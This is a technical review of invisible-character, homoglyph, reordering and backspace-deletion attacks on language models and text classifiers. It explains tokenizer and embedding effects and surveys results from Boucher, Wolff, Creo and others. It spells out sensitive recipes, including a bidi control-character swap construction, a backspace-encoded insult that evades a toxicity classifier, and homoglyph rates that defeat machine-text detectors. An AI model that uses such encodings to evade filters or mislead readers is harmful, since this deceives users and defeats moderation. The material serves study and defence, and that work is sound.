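A model with a byte-level tokenizer could learn from enough varied text that the Cyrillic а often stands in for a Latin a. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular large models recognise many homoglyphs, though most of the models failed on a look-alike of the digit 7 that people read easily.

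### Rare vectors

Boucher and colleagues expect a word with a homoglyph to get either a rarer, probably worse vector or the embedding of the unknown token. They use the unknown token to explain the Google Translate example, in which "paypal" with a Cyrillic а became "Папа" in Russian. In their account, the software replaces characters outside its vocabulary with unknown tokens and may then copy the unknown words from the input to the output. But copying would have left "paypal" in the Russian text with its Cyrillic letter. "Папа" is a different word, spelled p, a, p, a, which is "paypal" without the y and the l. The system probably processed the а as a Russian letter, though this is a guess, since nobody outside Google could inspect the system. An English-to-Russian translator has to be able to write that letter, and many translation systems use one vocabulary for both languages. In such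 a system, the vector for а is well trained, but on Russian text, and its combination with Latin letters in one word is unusual.

The evidence that models handle rare words badly comes from slightly earlier work on BERT. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Rare Words*, gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "A lime is a ___", and recorded its most probable words for the gap. For "lime" these were "lime", "lemon" and "fruit". For "kumquat" they were "noun", "horse" and "dog". The test covered thousands of words, grouped by their frequency in a Wikipedia corpus of almost a billion words. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all questions of 1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 in second place, 1/10 in tenth place, and so on. The table gives the results for the smaller BERT model.

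| BERT has to give | Under 10 occurrences | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| the opposite of the word | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.390 |
| its category (a lime is a fruit) | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| a related thing (samosa and pizza) | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.294 |
| the correct spelling of a misspelt word | 0.020 | – | – |

Scores rise with word frequency, except for one reversal among the opposites, where the two rarer groups have only about 100 words. The misspelt words are the closest match to homoglyphs. Schick and Schütze made them from common words by adding, dropping or swapping a letter, and BERT almost never recovered the original. When asked what "resigntaion" was a misspelling of, BERT ranked "king", "john", "son" and "death" highest.

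Most of the rare words have no vector of their own, so this is not quite evidence about rare vectors. BERT splits "unicycle" into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle", and each of those pieces is common. Schick and Schütze therefore searched for a single vector that would influence the surrounding words as the pieces do. Replacing the pieces with that vector hardly changed the scores. So a word in pieces behaves much as if it had one poor vector, even if the vector of every piece is well trained. This is roughly what Boucher and colleagues have in mind.

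### Human readers as the control

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019), an older study of look-alikes, provides more direct evidence about characters that do have their own vectors. Eger and colleagues wrote a program called VIPER that replaces each character in a text, with probability p, with one of up to 20 look-alikes. They took these from three sources: comparisons of character images, the official Unicode names (any character whose name mentions a small letter a counts as a neighbour of a), and a hand-made list with a single accented version of each letter. Most of the replacements are visibly different from the originals, so the altered text is harder for people to read than text with a Cyrillic а would be.

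Six people with native or near-native English tried to restore the original sentences. Even with 80% of characters replaced, they got at least 93% of characters right on average. They perfectly restored 75% of sentences with the hand-made accents, compared with 72.5% of unchanged sentences. This small gap is probably due to chance, since people make copying mistakes even with unchanged text and each set had at most 120 sentences.

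The software did much worse, with performance falling by up to 82% depending on the task. Three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on dropped below 60% of their normal accuracy when VIPER replaced 40% of characters. A program that converts spelling to pronunciation got 40% worse with 10% replaced. Detection of toxic comments held up best, losing 30% of its score at a replacement rate of 90%. But even at 10%, about a quarter of the toxic comments received a lower toxicity score. In 55% of those cases, VIPER had altered at least one word from a list of 20 offensive words, so an attacker who picked the words deliberately would need fewer changes.

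The software's results were nearly identical for the accents and for the look-alikes chosen by Unicode name, while the human readers found the accents much easier. People have more trouble the less the new glyph looks like the old one, but these models process code points, so for them é is as different from e as any other character is.

Eger and colleagues looked for the cause of the damage in the embeddings. Three of their four tasks used a version of the language model ELMo that builds its word vectors from characters. They gave it a separate, randomly initialized vector for each of the first 30,000 Unicode characters and took VIPER's replacements from the same range. Every altered character therefore had its own vector, so unknown tokens can't explain the damage in these systems.

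In character vectors trained on a billion words, the nearest neighbour of e was é, but most of the others were unrelated characters, many of them Chinese. None of the ten nearest neighbours of capital A looked like an A. Eger and colleagues think the neighbours are largely random, and that so many are Chinese, Japanese or Korean because those characters make up much of the range. A look-alike that rarely occurs in the training text probably keeps a vector close to its random starting value.

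They also tried replacing the learned vectors with the pixels of each character's image, so that characters with similar shapes get similar vectors. This helped a lot with pronunciation, where the model used the character vectors directly. It slightly worsened results on the word-labelling tasks, where ELMo's further layers processed the vectors first. Evidently, similar input vectors don't guarantee similar contextual representations.

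### Detectors of machine-written text

Several later experiments attacked programs that try to detect machine-written text. Wolff and Wolff (2020), in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, tested a RoBERTa classifier on 5,000 GPT-2 texts. It recognised 97.44% of the unaltered texts as machine-written. They then replaced 1.5% of the characters in each text, always using the same letter or pair of letters.

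| Replacement | Texts still recognised |
|---|---|
| a and e, both Cyrillic | 13.57% |
| e, Cyrillic | 16.11% |
| e with é | 18.11% |
| a, Cyrillic | 20.40% |
| c, Cyrillic | 36.94% |
| p, Cyrillic | 42.25% |

Replacing every a and every e cut the detector's recall to 0.26%. Replacing vowels does more damage than replacing the same number of consonants, which Wolff and Wolff note without explaining. Perhaps this is because vowels occur in all the short, very common words, such as "the" and "and", while c and p occur in few of them. The result for é, which is visibly different from e and common in ordinary text, shows that the attack doesn't depend on mixing alphabets.

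Detection can also fail without foreign characters. When Wolff and Wolff misspelt 5% of the words with common human errors, the detector recognised only 22.68% of the texts. The misspellings did almost as much harm as the Cyrillic а but altered fewer words, since replacing 1.5% of characters affects roughly one word in eleven. Misspelt words contain only ordinary Latin letters, but the tokenizer splits them into unusual pieces.

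Wolff and Wolff conclude that the detector had learned what is typical of machine text and labelled everything else human. GPT-2's predictions fit this. GPT-2 ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the actual next token ranked 14th on average in 50 machine-written texts and 128th in 50 human texts. Replacing every a and e with homoglyphs moved the average for the machine-written texts to 371st, which is further from unaltered machine text than human writing is.

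Creo and Pudasaini (2024), in *SilverSpeak*, extended these tests to seven detectors and five datasets. Each dataset had 1,000 human and 1,000 machine-written texts. They replaced 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of characters at random, or every character that has a look-alike. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

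where TP and TN count the machine-written and human texts that the detector labels correctly, FP counts human texts it labels as machine-written, and FN counts machine-written texts it labels as human. The value is 1 if every label is right, −1 if every label is wrong, and 0 if the labels have no relation to the truth. A detector that gets 970 of each 1,000 right scores 0.94.

Creo and Pudasaini chose the Matthews coefficient because other measures can hide a complete failure. A detector that labelled all 2,000 texts as machine-written would find every machine-written text, and half of its labels would be correct. Its F1 score, a popular measure that combines those two rates, would be 0.67, while its Matthews coefficient would be 0.

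The table gives the coefficient for six of the detectors on abstracts of academic papers, and the average over all detectors and datasets.

| Detector | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | All possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguGPT (RoBERTa) | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI's detector (RoBERTa) | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Binoculars | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
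| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| DetectGPT | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Average, all datasets | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The average score falls from 0.64 on clean text to −0.01 when every possible character is replaced, but most of the fall happens at a replacement rate of 5%. The average also includes detectors that barely worked even without homoglyphs. OpenAI's detector scored −0.21 on clean student essays, so homoglyphs did not cause its failure there.

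Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and DetectGPT rely on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to token i, given the tokens before it. Creo and Pudasaini argue that homoglyphs raise perplexity because they split words into more tokens and because the new tokens are less probable. Since the formula averages over N, the extra tokens raise perplexity only if they are less probable than the rest, which they usually will be in a mixed-alphabet word.

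Replacing 10% of the characters in one sample text with homoglyphs changed 70% of its tokenization under the tokenizer of the language model BLOOM-560m. If each letter were replaced independently with probability 0.1, a five-letter word would stay intact with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so only about 41% of such words would change. The measured figure may be higher because an altered word breaks into several new tokens, each of which counts as a change. Since the 70% comes from a single text, it is an example rather than an average.

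The seventh detector looks for a watermark and doesn't use embeddings at all. The text generator uses each token to pick a "green" list of favoured next tokens, and the detector counts how many tokens in a text come from the list that the previous token picks. Its score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share that would be green by chance. If either token of a neighbouring pair changes, the pair counts as green only by chance. When a share s of pairs survives, the expected z is therefore s times its old value, ignoring the change in T. With 70% of tokens altered independently, s would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The measured coefficient for this detector was 0.18 at a replacement rate of 5% and −0.01 at 10%. So homoglyphs can ruin a system through the token numbers alone.

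Creo and Pudasaini examined the embeddings of ArguGPT, a RoBERTa classifier. They removed its final layer, which turns a vector into a label, and averaged the embeddings that the network computes for each academic abstract. They then used the program UMAP to plot these averages on a plane. The clean abstracts formed two clusters, one of human texts and one of machine-written texts. The abstracts with 10% of their characters replaced by homoglyphs formed a third cluster, in which human and machine-written texts were mixed.

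This is the most direct look at what homoglyphs do to a text's embeddings. It fits ArguGPT's coefficient of 0.00, because the final layer can't separate texts whose embeddings reach it mixed together. It covers only one model, one dataset and one replacement rate. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the plot doesn't show how far the altered texts moved. The vectors are averaged after attention, so they don't show whether the strange tokens or the loss of the familiar words moved them.

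### The October 2026 replication

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, followed Wolff and Wolff's method with a RoBERTa detector trained on a newer collection of texts. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that the detector labelled human.

| Characters replaced | Average number per text | Texts that escaped | Mean detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
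| none | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

Creanga and Dinu say that homoglyphs turn common tokens into "rare or unknown ones", but they did not test this. The tokens can't be unknown to RoBERTa, whose byte-level tokenizer encodes a Cyrillic а as one or two tokens from its vocabulary. Mapping the look-alikes back to Latin letters cut the escape rate from 41% to 2%, which confirms that the swapped characters cause the failures but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

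The other half of their explanation, rare tokens, is plausible. Wolff and Wolff got a similar collapse from misspellings without any foreign characters, and the ELMo systems failed even though every character had a vector. Unknown tokens may well make things worse in models that have them. Attacking the same BERT model twice at the same positions, once with look-alikes in its vocabulary and once with look-alikes outside it, could show whether they do. Neither Creo and Pudasaini nor Creanga and Dinu made that comparison.

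The escape rate stops rising at a replacement rate of about 20%, whereas ArguGPT failed completely at 5%. At 20%, the mean score almost equals the share of texts that the detector still caught (0.590 against 59%). This suggests that most texts scored close to either 0 or 1, and that more replacements did not push the remaining ones over. A classifier must label even a text that resembles nothing in its training data, and detectors differ in which label they give. ArguGPT labelled such texts human. Creanga and Dinu's detector labelled 76.3% of human-written academic abstracts as machine-written even when the text was unaltered. In Creo and Pudasaini's tests, DetectGPT and Ghostbuster labelled more texts human at low replacement rates, but labelled nearly everything machine-written at high rates. Changing more letters can therefore make an attacker less likely to get the label they want.

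## Reorderings: text encoded in a different order from the one displayed

A reordering stores the visible characters of a text in a different order from the one on the screen, whereas invisible characters and homoglyphs leave that order unchanged. Every character a person sees is in the model's input with its usual code point, but the input may spell a different word or give a different number.

### Why text needs a direction

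Unicode stores text in logical order, roughly the order in which someone would type it. For English this is also the order on the screen. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but numbers and English names within them run from left to right, so a single line can change direction several times. The Unicode Consortium (2025) therefore specifies a bidirectional algorithm, which display software uses to position each character.

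The Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm uses a direction type assigned to each character. Letters have a strong direction and digits a weak one, while spaces are neutral and take the direction of the surrounding text. In one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, where capitals stand for Arabic letters, the stored text "car is THE CAR in arabic" appears as "car is RAC EHT in arabic". The space between the two Arabic words takes their direction, so they are displayed as a single right-to-left phrase.

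These rules don't always produce readable text, so Unicode also has invisible controls that a writer can insert.

| Control | Code point | Effect on the text after it | Closed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (LRE, RLE) | U+202A, U+202B | set the main direction of a passage | PDF, U+202C |
| Overrides (LRO, RLO) | U+202D, U+202E | force every character to run left to right or right to left | PDF, U+202C |
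| Isolates (LRI, RLI) | U+2066, U+2067 | set the main direction of a passage and place it as one block | PDI, U+2069 |
| First strong isolate (FSI) | U+2068 | the same, with the direction of the first strong character | PDI, U+2069 |

Latin letters and digits inside a right-to-left embedding or isolate still run from left to right, and only an override reverses them. Overrides have narrow legitimate uses, such as in part numbers that mix English, digits and Hebrew letters, and the Consortium advises writers to avoid them because of security concerns. According to Boucher, scammers have used them to disguise the extensions of malicious files. For example, a file name made up of "invoice", a right-to-left override and "fdp.exe" appears as "invoiceexe.pdf".

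Isolates can move whole passages. Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, put two left-to-right isolates inside a right-to-left one, the first containing "abc" and the second "def". The screen shows "defabc", because the blocks run from right to left while the letters inside each block run from left to right. By nesting isolates, an attacker can display a text in nearly any order.

The controls affect only the display. The Consortium says software should ignore them for everything else, including comparing text, finding word breaks and interpreting numbers. So under the standard, the number in the altered bank sentence is 4321.

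### The wrong account number

In that sentence, the right-to-left override U+202E comes just before the digits 4, 3, 2 and 1. Display software treats those digits as right-to-left characters, so it puts the 4 at the right-hand end, the 3 to its left, and so on, and the reader sees "1234". The attacker doesn't need to close the override, since its effect ends with the paragraph.

The French translation showed 4321 because the system copied the digits in their stored order but left out the override. If it had copied the override too, a French reader would also have seen 1234. Boucher says models commonly drop a lone control character because it often becomes an unknown token.

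An attacker who reorders text can rearrange the digits of a number but can't replace them. To divert a payment, the attacker would need an account whose number uses the same digits as the one displayed. Amounts are probably easier to exploit, since a payment displayed as 1900 could be stored as 9100.

### The swap construction

For their experiments, Boucher and colleagues needed a recipe that a search program could apply anywhere in a text. Their basic operation swaps two neighbours. To display x and then y while storing y first, it writes

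LRO LRI RLO LRI **y** PDI LRI **x** PDI PDF PDI PDF

This adds ten control characters, or 30 bytes in UTF-8. The right-to-left override in the middle swaps x and y. The isolates around x and y keep each one together as a block, so x or y can itself be the result of an earlier swap. The outer override and isolate keep the swap from affecting the surrounding text.

An override and its PDF would be enough to swap two letters in an English word. The other eight controls matter more with numbers, because digits that follow a right-to-left passage can become part of it and move to its left. If an attacker displayed "12" using only these two controls and continued with an ordinary "34", the screen would show "3412". The ten-character version works in both cases, so the search can use it without checking the context. In most words, however, the model receives eight more controls than the swap needs.

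The construction yields 2ⁿ⁻¹ encodings of an n-character string that all look the same. Boucher gives this number without a derivation, but it follows from how the swaps combine. Each swap joins neighbouring pieces and stores them in reverse order, so every block built by swaps is a run of characters stored backwards. An encoding is therefore a way of cutting the string into blocks and reversing each one. Each of the n − 1 gaps between characters either has a cut or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ possibilities.

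The eight stored orders for "1234" are 1234, 2134, 1324, 1243, 2143, 3214, 1432 and 4321. Storing 2134 takes one swap. Storing 4321 takes three nested or combined swaps with thirty control characters, although in the bank sentence a single override is enough. Isolates can produce some of the sixteen other orders, which swaps never do. For example, an attacker can display 1234 while storing 3412 by putting "34" and "12" in two left-to-right isolates inside a right-to-left one.

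Unlike homoglyphs, reorderings depend on how software implements the bidirectional algorithm rather than on the font. Boucher tested the construction in Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is based. Some programs, such as the text editor vim, show the code points of the controls instead of applying them.

### From stored order to embeddings

A reordering can add tokens for the controls, and the stored order changes the pieces of words and their positions.

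The table shows both effects for the bank number and for "black" with the l and the a swapped. The segmentations are illustrative and assume that the vocabularies contain "black" and all pairs of digits but not the control characters, and that every character outside the vocabulary gets its own unknown token.

| Tokenizer | 1234 | ⟨U+202E⟩4321 | black | black, l and a swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
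| Character pairs with an unknown token | 12 · 34 | unknown · 43 · 21 | black | b · 4 unknown · a · 2 unknown · l · 4 unknown · ck |
| WordPiece after BERT's clean-up | 12 · ##34 | 43 · ##21 | black | ba · ##lc · ##k |
| WordPiece without a clean-up | 12 · ##34 | unknown | black | unknown |
| Byte-level pairs | ␣12 · 34 | ␣ · E2 · 80 · AE · 43 · 21 | ␣black | ␣b · 12 bytes · a · 6 bytes · l · 12 bytes · ck |

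BERT's clean-up deletes the controls, and with them the extra tokens, but leaves "4321" and "balck" instead of the text the reader saw. Deleting the controls is what the Consortium asks of software that doesn't display text. Without a clean-up, WordPiece would lose the account number altogether, which is safer than reading a wrong number and sending the money to the wrong person. To recover the displayed text, software has to apply the controls before it deletes them.

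The three BERT models that resisted invisible characters help to separate the effect of the control characters from that of the changed order. Boucher reports that every system tested was vulnerable to at least three of the four classes, so these three must have been vulnerable to reorderings. If they ran with BERT's usual clean-up, the control characters never reached them, and the changed order alone made the attack work.

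The changed order affects embeddings even if every piece stays the same. Suppose BERT's tokenizer gave each digit its own token, and "Send" is token 0. The model's inputs for the digits would then be

clean: E[1] + P[4], E[2] + P[5], E[3] + P[6], E[4] + P[7]

altered: E[4] + P[4], E[3] + P[5], E[2] + P[6], E[1] + P[7]

where E[1] is the embedding of the digit 1 and P[4] is the vector for position 4. Both lists contain the same four token embeddings and the same four position vectors, in different pairs. Attention computes a weighted sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Without position vectors, the result for "account" would be identical in the two sentences, so everything the model can learn about the order of the digits comes from these pairs.

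When a tokenizer uses longer pieces, reordering changes the token embeddings too. The tokens "12" and "34" have different rows in the embedding table from "43" and "21". Reordering the letters of a word usually causes a larger change, since "black" has one well-trained vector, while "balck" is split into fragments whose vectors carry little information about colour.

### A different valid input, or nonsense

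"Send money to account 4321" is a well-formed sentence with no sign of damage, so the model translates it fluently and accurately. The same could happen with dates, prices or whole words. An attacker could put "Bob", "owes" and "Alice" in separate isolates, storing "Bob owes Alice" and displaying "Alice owes Bob". After a clean-up, each word would get its ordinary tokens, and only their order would be wrong. The swap construction can't produce this order, because it stores every block it moves letter by letter in reverse.

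Swapping letters inside a word usually gives nonsense. In Boucher's example, the question "A black box in your car?" is displayed normally but encoded with the l and the a of "black" swapped. The English-to-French system should have produced "Une boîte noire dans votre voiture ?", but it produced single letters, with "c h a" repeated almost to the end. A plain misspelling would probably have done less harm. The extra tokens are a likely cause, because the output resembles the repeated "Et" that five invisible characters caused in another sentence.

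Nonsensical output may be enough for an attacker who wants to hide a text from software. *Fact-Saboteurs* used all four kinds of change to hide evidence from an automated fact-checker, and its search for changes often altered the names and main verbs that a claim depended on. But an attacker who wants someone to act on the output needs it to look normal, and a string of single letters would alert any reader.

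The usual measurements count nonsense as a bigger error than a fluent wrong answer. Changing 1234 to 4321 takes four single-character edits, while the gibberish about the black box takes dozens, so the untargeted search by Boucher and colleagues would select the gibberish. BLEU would penalise the wrong account number only lightly, because the rest of the sentence matches. Average losses from reorderings are therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker can get a fluent wrong answer.

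Better models should cope better with misspelled words split into fragments, but not with reordered numbers. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen3-32B school maths problems with every character as a separate token. It solved 93.0% of them, compared with 95.6% under normal tokenization. This test involved no reordering, but it suggests that a strong model can make sense of a word in fragments, and the context would also help it to recognise "balck". Nothing in the bank sentence indicates that 4321 should be 1234, so even a perfect translator would make the same error.

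### Source code

Boucher and Anderson used the same controls to deceive people who review computer code. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, follows the stored order, while a reviewer reads the displayed one. Most programming languages reject stray controls in code but allow them in comments and quoted strings, where they can move text across the boundary between a comment and adjacent code. In one Python example, the displayed code subtracts 50 from Alice's balance of 100, but the balance stays at 100 because the word "return", which appears to be part of a comment, is an instruction that ends the function early. The trick worked in all twelve languages they tested, including C, Java and Rust.

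*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applied reorderings to the source code given to GPT models. It describes reversing a string and placing U+202E at both ends. Under Unicode's rules, the second U+202E doesn't close the first, so the rest of the line would be displayed backwards too. To hide the change in the middle of a line, an attacker needs to put U+202C at the end of the string instead.

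Starting in July 2021, Boucher and Anderson warned nineteen organisations before publishing, and nine committed to a patch. Rust's compiler now rejects code that contains the raw controls, and the GCC compiler warns about their misuse by default. The developers of LLVM, another compiler project, put the check in a separate tool because they were worried about speed, and Java's developers said the problem was for code editors to solve. Among editors, Visual Studio Code makes the controls visible and Emacs highlights suspicious ones. The code-hosting site GitHub shows a warning banner.

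These defences reject or reveal the controls, whereas BERT's clean-up silently deletes them. A strict rule would inconvenience few programmers. GitHub searched more than a billion public code changes from 2021 for unclosed controls in comments and strings and found 7,444, fewer than one in 100,000.

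## Deletions: characters the reader never sees but the model does

A deletion adds ordinary letters, digits or punctuation marks to the stored text, along with control characters meant to erase them from the screen.

### Backspace, delete and carriage return

The controls that can do this are the backspace (U+0008), the delete character (U+007F) and the carriage return (U+000D), all of which are older than Unicode. According to Boucher, the American character standard ASCII introduced delete and the carriage return in 1963 and the backspace in 1965, for teleprinters and punched tape. On tape, the delete character was a row with all seven holes punched, so an operator could cancel a mistake by punching over it. On a teleprinter, a backspace moved the printing position back one place and a carriage return moved it to the start of the line, without removing any ink.

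Terminals, the text windows that imitate those machines, still work in much the same way. A backspace moves the cursor one place to the left, and the next character replaces whatever is there. In Boucher's example, "Hello" followed by a carriage return character and "Goodbye World" displays as "Goodbye World", because the later text is long enough to cover the earlier text. In the opposite order, the screen would show "Helloye World".

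Boucher and colleagues used a pair of one ASCII character and a backspace in their experiments. TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking language models, has its own version of the pair, in which the character can be any of 94, from "!" to "~". A four-letter word has five places for a pair, counting both ends, so there are 470 ways to alter it with a single pair. Inserting one of the three zero-width characters gives only 15 ways, so a search program has many more chances to find a harmful deletion than a harmful zero-width insertion.

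The pair hides its decoy only if another character follows. TextAttack also tries inserting the pair after a word's last letter, and if that word ends the text, the decoy stays on the screen.

### The toxicity example

Boucher and colleagues gave a toxicity classifier the sentence "You are a coward and a fool." and it returned a score of 96.8%. They then stored the sentence as follows, where ⌫ stands for U+0008:

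You ak⌫re aq⌫ A⌫coward and a fov⌫J⌫ol.

The score fell to 8.2%. The five pairs, each a letter followed by a backspace, add ten code points to the original 28. A terminal displays the clean sentence because the next character covers each inserted letter: the r covers the k, and the space covers the q. Without the backspaces, the text is "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol.", in which four of the seven words have changed, including both insults.

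The table shows how different tokenizers would split "fool" in this example. These splits hold if the vocabularies contain "fool", "fo", "ol" and all single letters but no other matching pieces, and if only the byte-level vocabulary has an entry for the backspace. Moses is a program that many translation systems use to separate words and punctuation before splitting words into pieces.

| Tokenizer | fool | fov⌫J⌫ol |
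|---|---|---|
| Character pairs with an unknown token | fool | fo · v · unknown · J · unknown · ol |
| Character pairs after Moses | fool | fo · v · J · ol |
| WordPiece after BERT's clean-up | fool | fo · ##v · ##j · ##ol |
| WordPiece without a clean-up | fool | unknown |
| Byte-level pairs | ␣fool | ␣fo · v · 08 · J · 08 · ol |

In every row, the model no longer receives the embedding it learned for "fool". WordPiece without a clean-up replaces the whole word with the unknown token, as it would for a zero-width space, so the decoys make no difference there. In the other rows, the decoys "v" and "J" have their own tokens, which are common in training text but not in the middle of "fool".

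### What a clean-up leaves behind

BERT's clean-up deletes the backspace but has no reason to delete a letter. Let u be the text before the insertion, v the text after it, d the decoy and z a zero-width space. For a clean-up c that deletes control and format characters,

c(u z v) = u v

c(u d ⌫ v) = u d v

The first line is the original text, and the second is the same text with a typing error. An attacker who typed the decoy without a backspace to hide it would get the same output from the model.

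This explains why deletions worked on the three BERT models that ignored zero-width characters. If those models ran with the usual clean-up, no backspace reached them, and the decoys alone caused the errors.

The translation test in *Bad Characters* probably worked the same way. Its English-to-French model used the Moses tokenizer. Wang, Schroeder and Bojar's Python port of that tokenizer, *Source code for nltk.tokenize.moses*, has a rule labelled "Remove ASCII junk" that deletes every character from U+0000 to U+001F, including the backspace. Boucher doesn't specify which version of Moses the 2021 test used, but since the Python version is a port of the original program, the rule very likely applied.

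Moses treats the other two controls, carriage return and delete, differently. It turns a carriage return into a space before the junk rule runs. The delete character is outside that rule's range, so Moses keeps it and puts a space on either side, which splits the word and adds a token. Moses also keeps a zero-width space as a separate symbol. That would explain one of Boucher's French translations, in which "technology", with an invisible character after the first e, became "chnologie". Because of this code, the translation model received stray zero-width characters but not stray backspaces.

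Boucher's example of a deletion in translation fits this account. The sentence "This really is a must for our nation." has the letter a as a decoy inside "really" and "nation". The correct translation is "C'est vraiment une nécessité pour notre nation.", but the model produced "Cette réalyya est un incontournable pour la naissance de l'amour", roughly "This réalyya is a must for the birth of love". The model seems to have treated the damaged "really" as a name and spelled it out from its pieces as "réalyya", which isn't a French word.

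Evidence about spelling mistakes therefore applies directly to deletions. Boucher cites earlier research in which translation and classification models did poorly on misspelt text. BERT also did poorly in Schick and Schütze's tests, as did the detector in Wolff and Wolff's. Those mistakes were random or imitated human errors. A search that tries hundreds of decoys should find mistakes that harm the models more.

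Boucher and colleagues also compared hidden changes with five older attacks that make visible changes, two of them by misspelling words. With ten changes per text, the hidden changes fooled a RoBERTa classifier about as often as the older attacks did. RoBERTa's byte-level tokenizer keeps the backspaces, so they may have contributed to this result. Boucher and colleagues don't report a comparison of the same sentences with and without backspaces, which would show how much.

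### Decoys that make sense

A decoy can produce text that still makes sense. If it is a punctuation mark, both BERT's tokenizer and Moses usually split the word around it, so "cow!⌫ard" becomes "cow", "!" and "ard". A decoy that is a digit can change an amount. An attacker could store "50⌫00", which a terminal shows as 500 but a system with a clean-up reads as 5000.

Deletions can also hide whole words. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* gives the example of "I do not", five backspaces, and "authorise this", which is supposed to display as "I authorise this". A terminal would show "I d authorise this", because the example needs seven backspaces. With seven, if a clean-up step removes the backspace characters, the model reads the ordinary sentence "I do not authorise this", which means the opposite of what the reader sees.

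As with the reordered account number, nothing in such an input looks damaged, and a better model would make the same mistake. But the attacker can only add characters. The model still receives everything the reader sees, in the right order, so a deletion can turn 500 into 5000 but not into 50.

### Do deletions stay hidden?

Boucher and colleagues wrote in 2021 that deletions generally work on every platform because software varies little in how it carries them out, and Boucher repeated this in a 2024 thesis. But on their project website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, they describe deletions as platform dependent and say that they display as intended only in some settings, such as text printed with Python's print() function. Boucher also reports in the thesis that deletions left visible traces in most web browsers when placed on a test website, and that attackers would probably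 avoid them there.

The website is right, because browsers don't treat a backspace as an instruction to erase anything. In a discussion among browser developers, O'Callahan summarised Unicode's guidance as drawing such a control like any other character, with a missing-glyph symbol if the font has nothing for it. CSS, the standard for the appearance of web pages, requires browsers to show a visible glyph for every control character except the tab, the line feed and the carriage return, and to make one if the font's own glyph is invisible.

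Browsers have been slow to follow this rule. Firefox at one time ignored control characters on ordinary pages but displayed them in its source view and in editable text, according to Mozilla's *Bug 1148903*. When the setting for visible controls is on, Firefox draws a small box containing the character's code, according to jfkthame (2017), a Firefox developer. In another post, jfkthame noted that the result in Blink, the engine behind Chrome, depends on the font, because some fonts have an invisible glyph for these characters and others produce a box. Fujii (2024) reported in *ComplexTextController* that part of the text-drawing code in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, failed to show controls. The developers have since fixed it.

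| Software | Treatment of U+0008 | "fov⌫J⌫ol" on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, including Python's print() output | moves the cursor back one place | fool |
| Browser that follows the CSS rule | draws a visible mark | fov□J□ol |
| Chrome with an invisible glyph in the font | draws nothing | fovJol |
| Firefox with visible controls switched off | draws nothing | fovJol |

The decoy characters disappear only in the terminal. A browser that ignores the backspace hides the control character but leaves the decoys visible, and a browser that follows the standard makes them more conspicuous. Deletions on a web page therefore don't meet Boucher and colleagues' definition of a hidden change.

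Text editors also vary in how they display backspaces. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* describes repeated backspaces as invisible in most editors, but its experiments were fully automated and did not test this. Astral's *invalid-character-backspace (PLE2510)*, a rule in its Python code checker, warns about raw backspaces because editors and terminals show control characters differently. It recommends the two visible characters \b instead.

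### Where the attack can still work

Boucher and colleagues note that most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so a victim who copies a sentence from a terminal into a translator will usually paste only the visible text. Invisible characters and homoglyphs often survive copying, so an attacker can plant them in a message for a victim to copy. With deletions, the attacker generally has to submit the encoded text to the model directly.

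This rules out most attacks on the public. Suppose someone posts the coward sentence on a website to get it past a toxicity filter. It may well pass, but readers see "Acoward" and "fovJol", perhaps with boxes in place of the backspaces. If the filter cleans up its input, the backspaces achieve nothing that plain misspellings wouldn't. The insult is still readable, so the poster might not care, but the attack no longer depends on hidden characters.

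Anyone who can call a model from a program can easily submit backspaces directly, because JSON, the format in which most web services exchange text, has an escape code for them. XML 1.0, the basis of Word documents, bans the character. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* describes a test that inserted an "a" and a backspace before characters in JavaScript programs, then asked OpenAI's models whether each program matched its description. With every character altered, an early GPT-3.5 model answered correctly for only 15% of the programs, compared with 100% for clean code. The scoring is debatable, though. Without the backspaces, "return" becomes "araeatauaran", so the stored text isn't a working program, and "No" is a defensible answer.

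The attack deceives people as well as the model only if they view the text in a terminal, as sometimes happens with log files, datasets and the output of scripts. A researcher who prints a suspicious training example with Python would see "You are a coward and a fool." and might wonder why the classifier scored it so low. Printing the string with repr() would show the backspaces as escape codes.

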